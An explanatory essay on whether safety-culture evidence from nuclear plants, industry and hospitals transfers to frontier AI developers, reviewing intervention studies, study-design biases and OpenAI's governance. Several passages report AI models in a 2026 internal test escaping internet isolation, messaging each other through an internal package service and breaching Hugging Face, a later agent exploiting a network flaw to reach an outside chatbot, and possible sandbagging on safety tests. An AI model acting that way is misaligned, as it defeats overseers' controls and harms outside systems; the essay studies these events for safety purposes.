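# Applying Safety Culture Evidence from Industry and Hospitals to Frontier AI Developers

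## Safety culture and how frontier AI developers work

Safety culture is the set of shared values, habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats risk when safety competes with its other goals. The idea comes from nuclear power, and many other industries have since adopted it. Some have run deliberate programs, known as interventions, to change their safety culture or the behavior that depends on it. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now face a similar problem with a much newer product.

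### Culture, climate and management

The term "safety culture" dates from a report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The panel expanded the idea in a 1988 report on basic safety principles, according to IAEA (1998), and devoted a full report to it in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defined safety culture as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that makes nuclear plant safety an "overriding priority" and gets safety issues the attention "warranted by their significance". The 2016 definition in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiation protection glossary entry, is almost the same but doesn't mention nuclear plants.

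In 1992 the panel re-examined the Chernobyl accident and concluded that it had "flowed from deficient safety culture" (quoted in *Much ado about safety culture*, 2006). The panel blamed both the people at the plant and the Soviet organizations that designed, operated and regulated reactors.

Under the IAEA definition, a safety issue should get the attention it deserves, but managers still have to work out how much that is. Reactor managers can draw on decades of engineering, while a company with a new kind of hazard has less to go on. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, reports that no universal definition exists and lists several alternatives to the IAEA's, including "The way we do things around here".

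Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture. It is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much priority their workplace currently gives safety. Staff might be asked, for example, whether their manager would back them if they delayed a launch over a safety concern. People sometimes give polite answers rather than candid ones, and their answers can shift after one bad month, so a climate score is evidence about the culture but a poor substitute for it.

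Formal safety management is what a company sets down in writing, such as procedures, assigned roles and audits. In the foreword to IAEA (2002), the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called formal systems essential and winning the workforce's commitment equally important. A company can easily have one without the other. For example, under a rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when automated monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is part of formal management, but whether a tired engineer actually stops an expensive run at minute 31, with colleagues waiting on the result, depends on culture.

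That engineer faces production pressure, the push to deliver faster or cheaper, which competes with safety for time, money and attention. If the engineer lets the run continue and nothing bad happens, the company may have had a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### The life of a frontier model

Frontier AI developers all follow roughly the same steps with a new model. They train it, test it, let their own staff use it, decide whether to release it, and monitor it after release. The steps overlap, and testing never fully stops. OpenAI is a useful example because it published a good deal about its process in 2026, most of it after an accident.

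In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the sequence of events. The models wrote files into an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents (separate working copies of a model) that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day. Busy people can easily mistake a warning like this crash for ordinary IT trouble.

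**Training** has two main parts. First the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. At this stage the model may be running programs and using tools, so much that no human could read through it all. Research leaders typically decide which runs to start. A warning can come from automated monitoring or from a researcher who notices something odd, but it can be missed if nobody is monitoring that run. This happened in July at OpenAI, which had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models used tools. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the model that escaped was in an unmonitored run because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face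 breach*).

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and a near miss on September 20 gives some idea of how well it works. An agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. If the alert counted as top priority, they far exceeded the 30 minutes allowed by the rule, which was then a month old. OpenAI has also built a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This can shorten only the time spent carrying out the order, and it isn't clear how much of the September delay was spent on that rather than on deciding to stop.

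During **testing**, staff try to find out what the model can do. At OpenAI, they run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for an internal advisory group, which can ask for slower and deeper work, such as having human experts attack the model. A warning can be lost in the write-up, because someone has to judge which observations are worth passing on. Testing can also fail to produce a warning in the first place. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it is studying the possibility that models will deliberately underperform on safety tests.

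The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

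**Use inside the company** gets less public attention than release, and probably deserves more. The model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, treats this as a major change in danger. The company requires a safety review before the move, including tests of whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and monitors all use afterward. Employees can now also notice problems as they work with the model. An engineer who sees it do something strange can report it, but a deadline that afternoon makes it very tempting to just run the task again.

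### The release decision

Most large developers use a safety framework to decide whether to release a model. The framework is a set of published rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though some of the policies differ substantially from the rest.

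The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses "severe harm", meaning events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the first of two thresholds, "High", if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, in which case OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

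OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the Capabilities Report and a second report on safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse the decision.

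On paper, leadership holds most of the power. It appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the severe risks. Somebody has to make the decision, but if the chief executive hears a warning and discounts it, only the board and its committee are left to act on it, and they have to find out about it first. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations under a company policy on raising concerns.

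Developers sometimes decide against release. In 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety worries (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it as of late November 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a separate document for complying with Californian and European law. When it was published, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity, under the existing framework, although in version 2 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Later in September, OpenAI's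 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The advisory group and the board committee both kept their roles in the company's November account, so the 2025 decision chain is still the best available guide to who decides.

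**After release**, the number of users and uses rises sharply, and some users try to cause harm. OpenAI combines AI agents with human reviewers to look for misuse across many accounts. Warnings can also come from employees, customers, regulators or the press. The company investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not harm followed, 日本時事新聞 reports, so near misses should count. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appointed, makes the final decision, including on incidents that would embarrass the company.

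### What differs from a plant or a ward

Frontier AI developers differ from chemical plants and hospital wards in several ways that make safety programs harder to run or to judge, though people disagree about whether AI is a special case.

Nobody has a full catalogue of the hazards of frontier AI, whereas an industrial plant has a long record of valves that stick and tanks that overheat. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if staff can identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the capability behind it. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude dangers that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, it would have been hard to foresee that a package service would become a message board for AI agents. Pachocki said afterward, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." That advice is reasonable, but it is very hard to turn into a checklist.

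Frontier AI developers also have few injuries to count. A hospital can track infections, and a factory can track crushed hands, to see whether the number falls after a safety program starts. But most of the harms that AI safety frameworks address have never happened. Even the lower threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A developer could go years without such an incident even if its safety culture were terrible.

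Frontier AI developers change their products often. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its legally required safety report, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A developer that spent two years evaluating a staff training program would probably replace the model its staff work on several times before it had results.

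Developers also compete over release dates, and safety work takes time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill for the model activity it covers, money that a competitor saves by skipping the monitoring. Under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

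Some of the differences help AI developers. They can keep nearly complete digital logs of what their models do, which is how OpenAI could reconstruct the September near miss almost to the minute. A ward sister trying to work out who said what before a drug error has no comparable logs. However, AI developers' logs record much less of what people said to each other, and they only work as a warning if someone reads them in time.

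The industry is also small. There are thousands of hospitals, but only a dozen or so AI companies have published safety frameworks, so a practice that works could in principle spread through the whole field after a few decisions.

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and competitors are eager to hire them. A senior AI researcher who objects to a risky shortcut is therefore usually harder to replace than a nurse or a process operator who does the same. This gives researchers bargaining power that most workers in older industries never had, though they may not choose to use it for safety.

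## What studies in industry and hospitals have shown

Hospitals and industrial companies often get better survey scores after a program to improve safety culture. It is less clear whether their staff behave differently, and there is very little good evidence that fewer people get hurt.

Most of these programs rely on a chain of effects. An intervention convinces staff that their workplace takes safety seriously, and their answers to a safety climate survey improve. They start to behave more safely, for example by speaking up about a wrong drug dose, and harm falls. Researchers can measure any of these effects, but they usually choose the survey because it is quick and cheap, while a drop in deaths can take years and thousands of patients to detect. As a result, there is less evidence about behavior than about survey answers, and the least about harm.

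### Survey scores

Much of the research comes from hospitals. *Promoting a culture of safety as a patient safety strategy* (2013), a systematic review by Weaver and colleagues, covers 33 studies of hospital programs to improve safety culture or climate. Team training, which teaches staff to communicate better, improved survey scores in 16 of 20 studies. Programs that combined several changes improved scores in 6 of 8.

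These results do not mean that the next program has an 80% or 75% chance of working. The counts give every statistically significant improvement equal weight, whatever its size. Świtalski, Wnuk and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities*, judged the quality of the 33 studies to be low, and the studies differed too much to pool into a single estimate.

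Świtalski and colleagues searched for existing reviews up to May 2022 and still relied on Weaver and colleagues for their evidence on culture programs, which suggests that the field had advanced little in nine years. *Mapping Strategies for Strengthening Safety Culture* (Pacenko, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review of 58 studies, so it catalogs what people have tried rather than estimating how well it works.

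### The trouble with before-and-after studies

Most of the studies in Weaver and colleagues' review compared scores before and after a program. Without a comparison group, this method tends to make programs look better than they are, partly because organizations often start a safety program after a bad year, when scores would probably have improved anyway.

A hypothetical company has 80 equally dangerous sites, each averaging 10 injuries a year over the long run. Chance alone will give some sites a bad year, and the 20 worst might average 14 injuries. The company picks ten of those 20 at random and gives them a new safety program, which has no effect. Meanwhile, newer equipment cuts injuries by 10% at every site.

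The next year, the ten sites with the program can expect about 9 injuries each. The end of their bad luck accounts for the drop from 14 to 10, and the equipment accounts for the drop from 10 to 9. In a before-and-after study, the useless program would appear to cut injuries by 36%. Anyone who checked the ten sites without the program would find the same fall from 14 to 9 and realize that the program had done nothing.

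Statisticians call the return from 14 to 10 regression to the mean. The fall from 10 to 9 is a background trend. Both also make effective programs look more effective than they are. If the program itself cut injuries by 10%, its sites would go from 14 to 8.1, an apparent reduction of 42%. Survey scores can also exaggerate a program's effect when a ward starts the program just after an unusually bad survey.

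Publication bias adds to the problem. If ten companies ran the same useless program, their results would vary by chance, and the companies with the best results would be the most likely to publish. A reviewer of the published studies would then find mostly apparent successes. Comparison groups don't fix this, because people can also choose not to publish a disappointing controlled study.

Hospital research suggests that the bias is real. *Strategies for improving patient safety culture in hospitals* (Morello, Lowthian and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 studies that used a climate survey. Thirteen only compared a hospital or ward with its own past, and almost all of these reported some improvement. The other eight had a comparison group over the same period, and four of those found little or no effect on climate scores.

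In one of the controlled studies, scores rose over time among staff with and without team training, with no significant difference between the two groups. Without the untrained group, the training would have looked like a success. Morello and colleagues suggest that filling in a safety survey may itself raise scores by making staff think about safety.

Surveys that measure many dimensions of safety culture also give researchers many chances to find an improvement by luck. One team-training study reported improvement on 2 of 12 dimensions. If the 12 were independent, a program with no effect would have a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level, and about a 12% chance of producing two or more. Survey dimensions tend to be correlated, so the true odds are different, but improvement on 2 of 12 is weak evidence that the training worked.

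Broad programs run within a single unit, in which staff use a structured method to find, report and fix safety problems on their own ward, had somewhat better results. Scores improved in one controlled study, and six studies without a comparison group had similar results. The evidence for leadership walk rounds, in which executives visit wards to talk about safety, is weaker. In the one randomized trial, scores improved only among nurses who had taken part in a walk round, and those nurses may already have cared more about safety.

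### Behavior and harm

Of Weaver and colleagues' eight studies of broad programs, six found better survey scores, two found better care processes, and one found fewer medical errors, according to Świtalski and colleagues. These numbers don't show that the other programs failed to improve care or reduce errors, because some researchers may have measured only survey scores. Some of the team-training research also found shorter delays and fewer adverse events, meaning harm caused by patients' care rather than their illness.

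Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2011) used stricter criteria in *The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance*. Studies had to measure objectively how well health professionals performed or how patients fared. They also needed a fairly strong design, such as a randomized trial, a before-and-after study with a comparison group, or an interrupted time series. In an interrupted time series, researchers take many measurements before and after a change to see any existing trend.

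A review of strategies to change organisational culture in healthcare found 4,239 records, but only two studies qualified. Both reported positive results, but both were at high risk of bias, and only one measured clinical outcomes. A second version of the review, Cochrane's *Strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance*, also found 4,239 records but included no studies. The difference matters little, because neither version identified a strategy that hospitals in general could rely on. This evidence is too weak to show whether culture programs help patients.

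Parmelli and colleagues stopped searching for studies in October 2009, but more recent assessments are not much more encouraging. In a plan for a new review, *What effect do safety culture interventions have on health care workers*, Finn, Mellon and colleagues (2022) say there is only weak evidence that interventions improve safety culture. They also report inconsistent evidence on whether the interventions affect patient outcomes such as falls, pressure ulcers and readmissions. But in their abstract they call the impact on patient outcomes "established", so a manager who read only the abstract would be too confident that the interventions help patients.

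Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that safety climate scores predict injuries at least as well as other known risk factors do, including unguarded physical hazards. This makes it more plausible that a program that raises the scores would also reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that it would. Competent managers might produce both high scores and few injuries, or staff may rate their workplace as safe because nobody has been hurt there lately. In either case, a program could raise the score without changing the injury rate.

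Narrower changes to how people work have sometimes had measurable effects on patients. Świtalski and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of nine studies in which nurses used a set structure to hand over patients. Medication errors fell by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect, and the results for complications and adverse events were not statistically significant. Clinical supervision, in which more experienced staff guide their colleagues, was associated with a much larger difference. Across 14 studies, the risk of death was 24% lower with supervision, though this evidence was of low quality. In a subgroup of nine surgical studies, the risk was 32% lower and the evidence was of moderate quality.

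However, a senior doctor who notices and corrects a mistake can save a patient even if no one's attitudes change, so supervision is not really a test of culture change. When a culture program includes new checks or closer supervision, they may account for most of any improvement.

Disasters are even harder to study. A plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has a 98% chance of getting through a two-year study without one. A program that halved the risk would raise that to 99%. Even a study of a few dozen plants could not detect the difference.

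### Company projects

One of the most useful evaluations in industry comes from the Netherlands, where Hale and colleagues (2010) studied 17 projects in 29 companies as part of an initiative by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011), written for the US nuclear regulator, describes it as a before-and-after study. The companies wanted to change their culture as a way to reduce accidents.

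Most of the companies changed several things at once, which makes it hard to know what worked. Hale and colleagues could still compare the successful projects with the failures. The successful ones tended to have dialogue with employees about safe working, support from top management, and a charismatic, creative and persistent coordinator.

All of this is believable, but 17 projects is a small sample, and a comparison of successful and unsuccessful projects can be distorted by hindsight. A coordinator whose project has just halved injuries probably seems more charismatic than one whose project has failed. Dialogue and management support are easier to copy than charisma, so a company that wants to use the finding could start with those two and then choose a coordinator who has enough time and standing to keep going for years.

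A Dutch maker of reinforced concrete elements involved workers and their immediate supervisors much more in spotting hazards and deciding how to remove them, and ran workshops on risk awareness. The researchers had systematic observations of behavior, and injury figures for the three years before the program began and the four years after. Behavior, climate scores and injuries all improved significantly. This is about as close as the industrial research comes to following the whole chain from safety program to injuries at one company, although the study had no randomized comparison.

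A fork-lift truck maker introduced many of the same elements, and its injuries fell too, but most of the decline came before the main interventions started. If the researchers had compared only the first year with the last, they could easily have credited the program with an improvement it didn't cause.

The newest review is *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, February 2026), which gathered research for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The researchers used articles suggested by experts and a targeted search of Google Scholar, so they may have missed disappointing results that a full systematic review would have caught. They sorted the research under ten traits of a good safety culture and found no interventions for two of them, a questioning attitude and careful decision-making. This gap is a problem for frontier AI developers, whose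 staff need both when they decide whether a strange test result should delay a release.

The most striking case in their review is a regulator-sponsored railroad program. Workers gave each other feedback on unsafe behavior, teams analyzed and resolved safety problems, and leaders received training. At-risk behavior fell by 80%, and derailments and incidents fell by 81%. According to Beckel and colleagues, the railroad also moved from punishing people to exchanging information without blame. Drops this large are hard to dismiss, but estimating how much the program caused requires comparing them with changes over the same years in places that didn't have it.

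Branch and Olson had been more pessimistic in 2011. They searched widely, including research on organizational change outside safety, and found "no simple recipe" for improving a safety culture. They wrote that deliberate attempts to change established organizations often fail.

Some of those failures may be due to poor execution. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, argue that researchers should record how an organization carries out a program, because otherwise they may blame the program when the organization never properly ran it. Something like this may have happened in a large British hospital initiative, which had a negligible effect on climate scores. The evaluators thought hospitals had generally underestimated the resources and support needed. Morello and colleagues report that researchers in other hospital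 studies also often attributed weak results to a gap between what managers said they were doing and what was happening on the wards.

Before-and-after studies exaggerate what programs achieve, while poor execution can hide what a good program might have achieved. The exaggeration probably matters more for readers of the published research, because most published results are positive and most study designs are weak.

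### How much confidence the evidence allows

It is reasonable to be highly confident that safety climate survey scores often rise after team training or a broad safety program, and that a rise without a comparison group is poor evidence that the program caused it. Such a rise is even poorer evidence that harm has fallen. An executive who presents a better safety climate score as proof that the company is safer is claiming much more than the research supports.

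The evidence supports moderate confidence that some programs improve safety climate, at least for a while. About half of the controlled studies found an improvement, which is more than one would expect if no program worked. The best evidence is for broad programs within a single unit. Management support and real dialogue with staff probably also help a program succeed. The Dutch projects and the hospital failures both suggest this, and there is no obvious reason to think the opposite.

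The evidence supports only **low confidence** that culture programs reduce serious harm. The results from the railroad and the concrete company are encouraging, but they are only two cases, and nobody knows how many similar programs achieved nothing and went unpublished. Confidence that any gains last should also be low, because only 7 of the 21 studies in Morello and colleagues' review ran for longer than a year. When a program with six components succeeds, researchers usually can't tell which of them an organization could safely leave out.

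## Judging whether a finding will carry over to an AI developer

A program that worked in one place can achieve very little in another, even when the two places look alike. This happened when two of the best-known safety programs in medicine spread from some hospitals to others. Borrowing a practice from a hospital or a nuclear plant is harder for an AI developer, because the settings differ much more.

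### Two hospital programs that traveled badly

Intensive care patients often have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart and can let bacteria into the blood. In 2004, hospitals in Michigan began a program called Keystone to prevent these infections. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported that the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line in) to 1.4 within 18 months. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

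Keystone became famous for its checklist of five practices, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, but the program also included other measures. Hospitals put the necessary supplies in one cart. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Infection-control specialists already working at the hospitals counted infections by a national definition, and each unit regularly saw its own numbers. The researchers also asked chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, which only 19% of the hospitals had been putting in their central-line kits. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so the study can't show what the checklist would have done alone.

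Between 2009 and 2011, England copied the program in more than 200 units under the name Matching Michigan. The infection rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48. On a simple before-and-after comparison, this nearly matched the estimated drop of up to 66% in Michigan.

However, the English units joined in groups at different times, and those still waiting improved just as fast as those already in the program. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the program didn't target, fell at the same rate, so nobody could tell the program's effect from the background trend. The program may still have had an effect, because the waiting units had heard about Michigan and could read the materials online, and some of them probably started early. Units also differed a lot in how they detected and reported infections, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units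 in England*, an account of the national surveillance program that followed.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff at work in 19 units, 17 of which were in the program. Staff in one unit thought the program had transformed their care. Staff in five said it had boosted efforts they were already making, and in the other 11 participating units it changed little.

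This is partly because English hospitals had less left to fix. The recommended practices had been national policy since 2007, and one senior doctor said the only new thing was basically "wearing a hat". In one unit, somebody crossed out the program's name on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The English program also had much less contact between hospitals. Michigan's units had weekly calls for the first six weeks and met for workshops every six months, while each English group attended two training events and mostly skipped the calls. A government agency ran the English program, after years of infection targets that many staff had found harsh.

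The checklist itself hardly carried over. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use it while putting in the line, and staff in only two did so consistently. In one interview, a junior doctor described putting in lines with gloves as the only protective clothing, because the senior doctor in charge wouldn't allow anything else.

Staff in the unit that changed the most discovered that their infection rate was far higher than they had assumed. A determined senior doctor then told nurses to interrupt anyone who broke the rules, and had them watch the senior doctors too. Some other units also found high rates but dismissed them as bad data.

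Dixon-Woods and colleagues think Keystone probably did work in Michigan, even though the original study had no comparison group. One reason is that a later randomized trial in another setting found that hospitals using the program improved by more than the background trend.

The surgical safety checklist has a similar history. It prompts the operating team to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) examined its introduction in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) later examined 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically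 significant.

The Ontario result is compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, so it doesn't show that the checklist is useless. But it isn't compatible with anything like the near-halving in the first eight hospitals. Both studies compared hospitals with their own past, so both have the weaknesses of that design. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The province had also begun requiring hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but those reports don't show whether staff stopped to listen.

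### Support factors and the transport formula

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give a general account of such failures in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. A good study shows that a program worked in one place. Concluding that it will work elsewhere also requires knowing its support factors, the conditions it needs to have its effect.

One of their examples is California's decision in the 1990s to cut class sizes across the whole state, after smaller classes had improved pupils' results in a large experiment in Tennessee. California suddenly needed thousands more teachers and classrooms. Many of the new teachers lacked full qualifications, and the results were disappointing. Tennessee's experiment had depended on a supply of decent teachers, which was easy to overlook because the schools there had one.

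Support factors are often hard to see because a study can't show that an advantage matters if every unit in the study has it. Michigan's hospitals already employed people to count infections, and Pronovost and colleagues pointed out that nothing similar existed for most other patient safety problems. A hospital without those people could adopt the whole program and still not know whether it was working.

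If researchers know which conditions matter, they can sometimes calculate what a program will do elsewhere. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study the mathematics of cause and effect, worked out when this is legitimate, including in their 2014 paper *External Validity*. In the simplest case, one takes the effect the study found in each type of unit and averages these effects, weighting each by how common that type is in the new setting:

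effect in the new setting = sum over all types of (effect in that type × share of that type in the new setting)

A hypothetical program encourages staff to report near misses. It raises the share of near misses they report by 30 percentage points in units where they quickly hear what happened to their reports, and by 5 points in units where they hear nothing. In a company where 80% of units give quick feedback and the rest give none, the program should add 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points. In a second company, where 20% of units give quick feedback, it should add 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. The program has the same effect on each type of unit in both companies, but someone who applied the first company's 25-point figure to the second would overestimate the effect there by a factor of 2.5.

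The formula can fail in several ways, and most of them are likely at an AI developer.

This calculation fails if the new setting differs in some other respect that changes the effect. Suppose that half of the units with quick feedback in the first company also face a launch every month, that the original study included no such units, and that the program adds only 10 points in these units. The true gain is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points instead of the predicted 25, and no one could have detected the error from the original data.

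The calculation also fails when the new setting contains a type of unit that nobody has studied, because there is no measured effect to include in the sum. It can fail if the program changes the share of units of each type, for instance by prompting managers to give more feedback, or if units influence one another, as Michigan's units probably did when they compared results. The program must also have caused the effects measured within each type, which might instead result from, say, units joining after a bad year.

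The formula predicts what will happen in units as they are. It doesn't imply that a manager who introduces quick feedback will raise a unit's gain from 5 points to 30. The units with quick feedback may have had better managers, which could explain both the feedback and the larger gains.

The biggest problem for frontier AI is missing data. None of the hospital and factory studies included a team that trains frontier models, so there are usually no data to support a number in the formula. The formula is still useful because anyone who applies it to a proposed program has to say which conditions matter and how many teams meet them. The case for the program then has to rest on an argument about how it works, and people disagree about how much such arguments can justify.

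### The dispute over older industries

Some safety researchers think older industries already have most of the lessons that AI developers need. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is an alien technology for which people must reinvent safety. In the disasters they review, somebody usually knew about the hazard and the organization failed to act. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI developer could make the same mistake by changing a danger threshold instead of addressing the danger.

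David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, came to a similar view. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants developers to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in research and testing, improving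 live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so his essay is good evidence that at least one well-placed employee thought the company was taking too little care. It is much weaker evidence that nuclear methods would help. Nuclear engineers can rely on a backup pump because they know how pumps fail and can make it unlikely that both will fail together, but two safeguards around an AI model might share a weakness nobody has discovered.

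By contrast, some online commenters who have looked at high-reliability organizations expect most of their practices not to fit AI. These organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. The commenters argue that checklists work in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well enough to write good ones, which is mostly not true of AI research. Staff given a burdensome practice that doesn't suit their work will follow it mechanically and then start skipping steps. When nothing bad happens, skipping steps becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

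One commenter who was otherwise skeptical of applying lessons from other industries thought AI developers could learn from airline accidents that happened because junior pilots were too timid to tell the captain about a mistake.

Improving safety culture may also take too long. One participant in those discussions cited a group of five hospitals that needed roughly eight years of management and cultural change to cut serious harm. Some AI researchers expect AI to match human abilities sooner than that.

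David Manheim's 2023 preprint on building a culture of safety for AI explains why the usual methods might not work. People become careful around hazards that they meet every day and could be hurt by, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. Safety cultures also rely heavily on routines such as drills and checklists, which deal with hazards people already know. Manheim still considers culture essential, because audits and standards become a formality at a company that doesn't care about safety. But AI developers will need something other than routine to sustain it. Manheim's suggestions include red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

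The two sides agree on a good deal. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that a safety culture can't be installed like an operating system. They cite experiments where an appointed devil's advocate had little effect, because the dissent wasn't sincere or everyone knew it was an exercise. They also warn that documentation can become an expensive ritual. Both sides would therefore find it plausible that a developer could buy a hospital program, run it for a year and get only paperwork.

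People disagree about how much of the danger from AI is already known and ignored. Challenger is the classic case of a known danger. Engineers warned that the cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working, and managers launched anyway. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, about 1 in 68.

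The July 2026 breach at OpenAI supports both sides. NASA's engineers would have recognized that OpenAI had made the mistake of underestimating its own model, but they would have been no more likely than anyone else to foresee how its agents would get around the controls. Kroll and colleagues also explicitly exclude risks from hypothetical future AI, which limits how far their confidence applies to companies whose safety frameworks mostly address harms that haven't happened yet.

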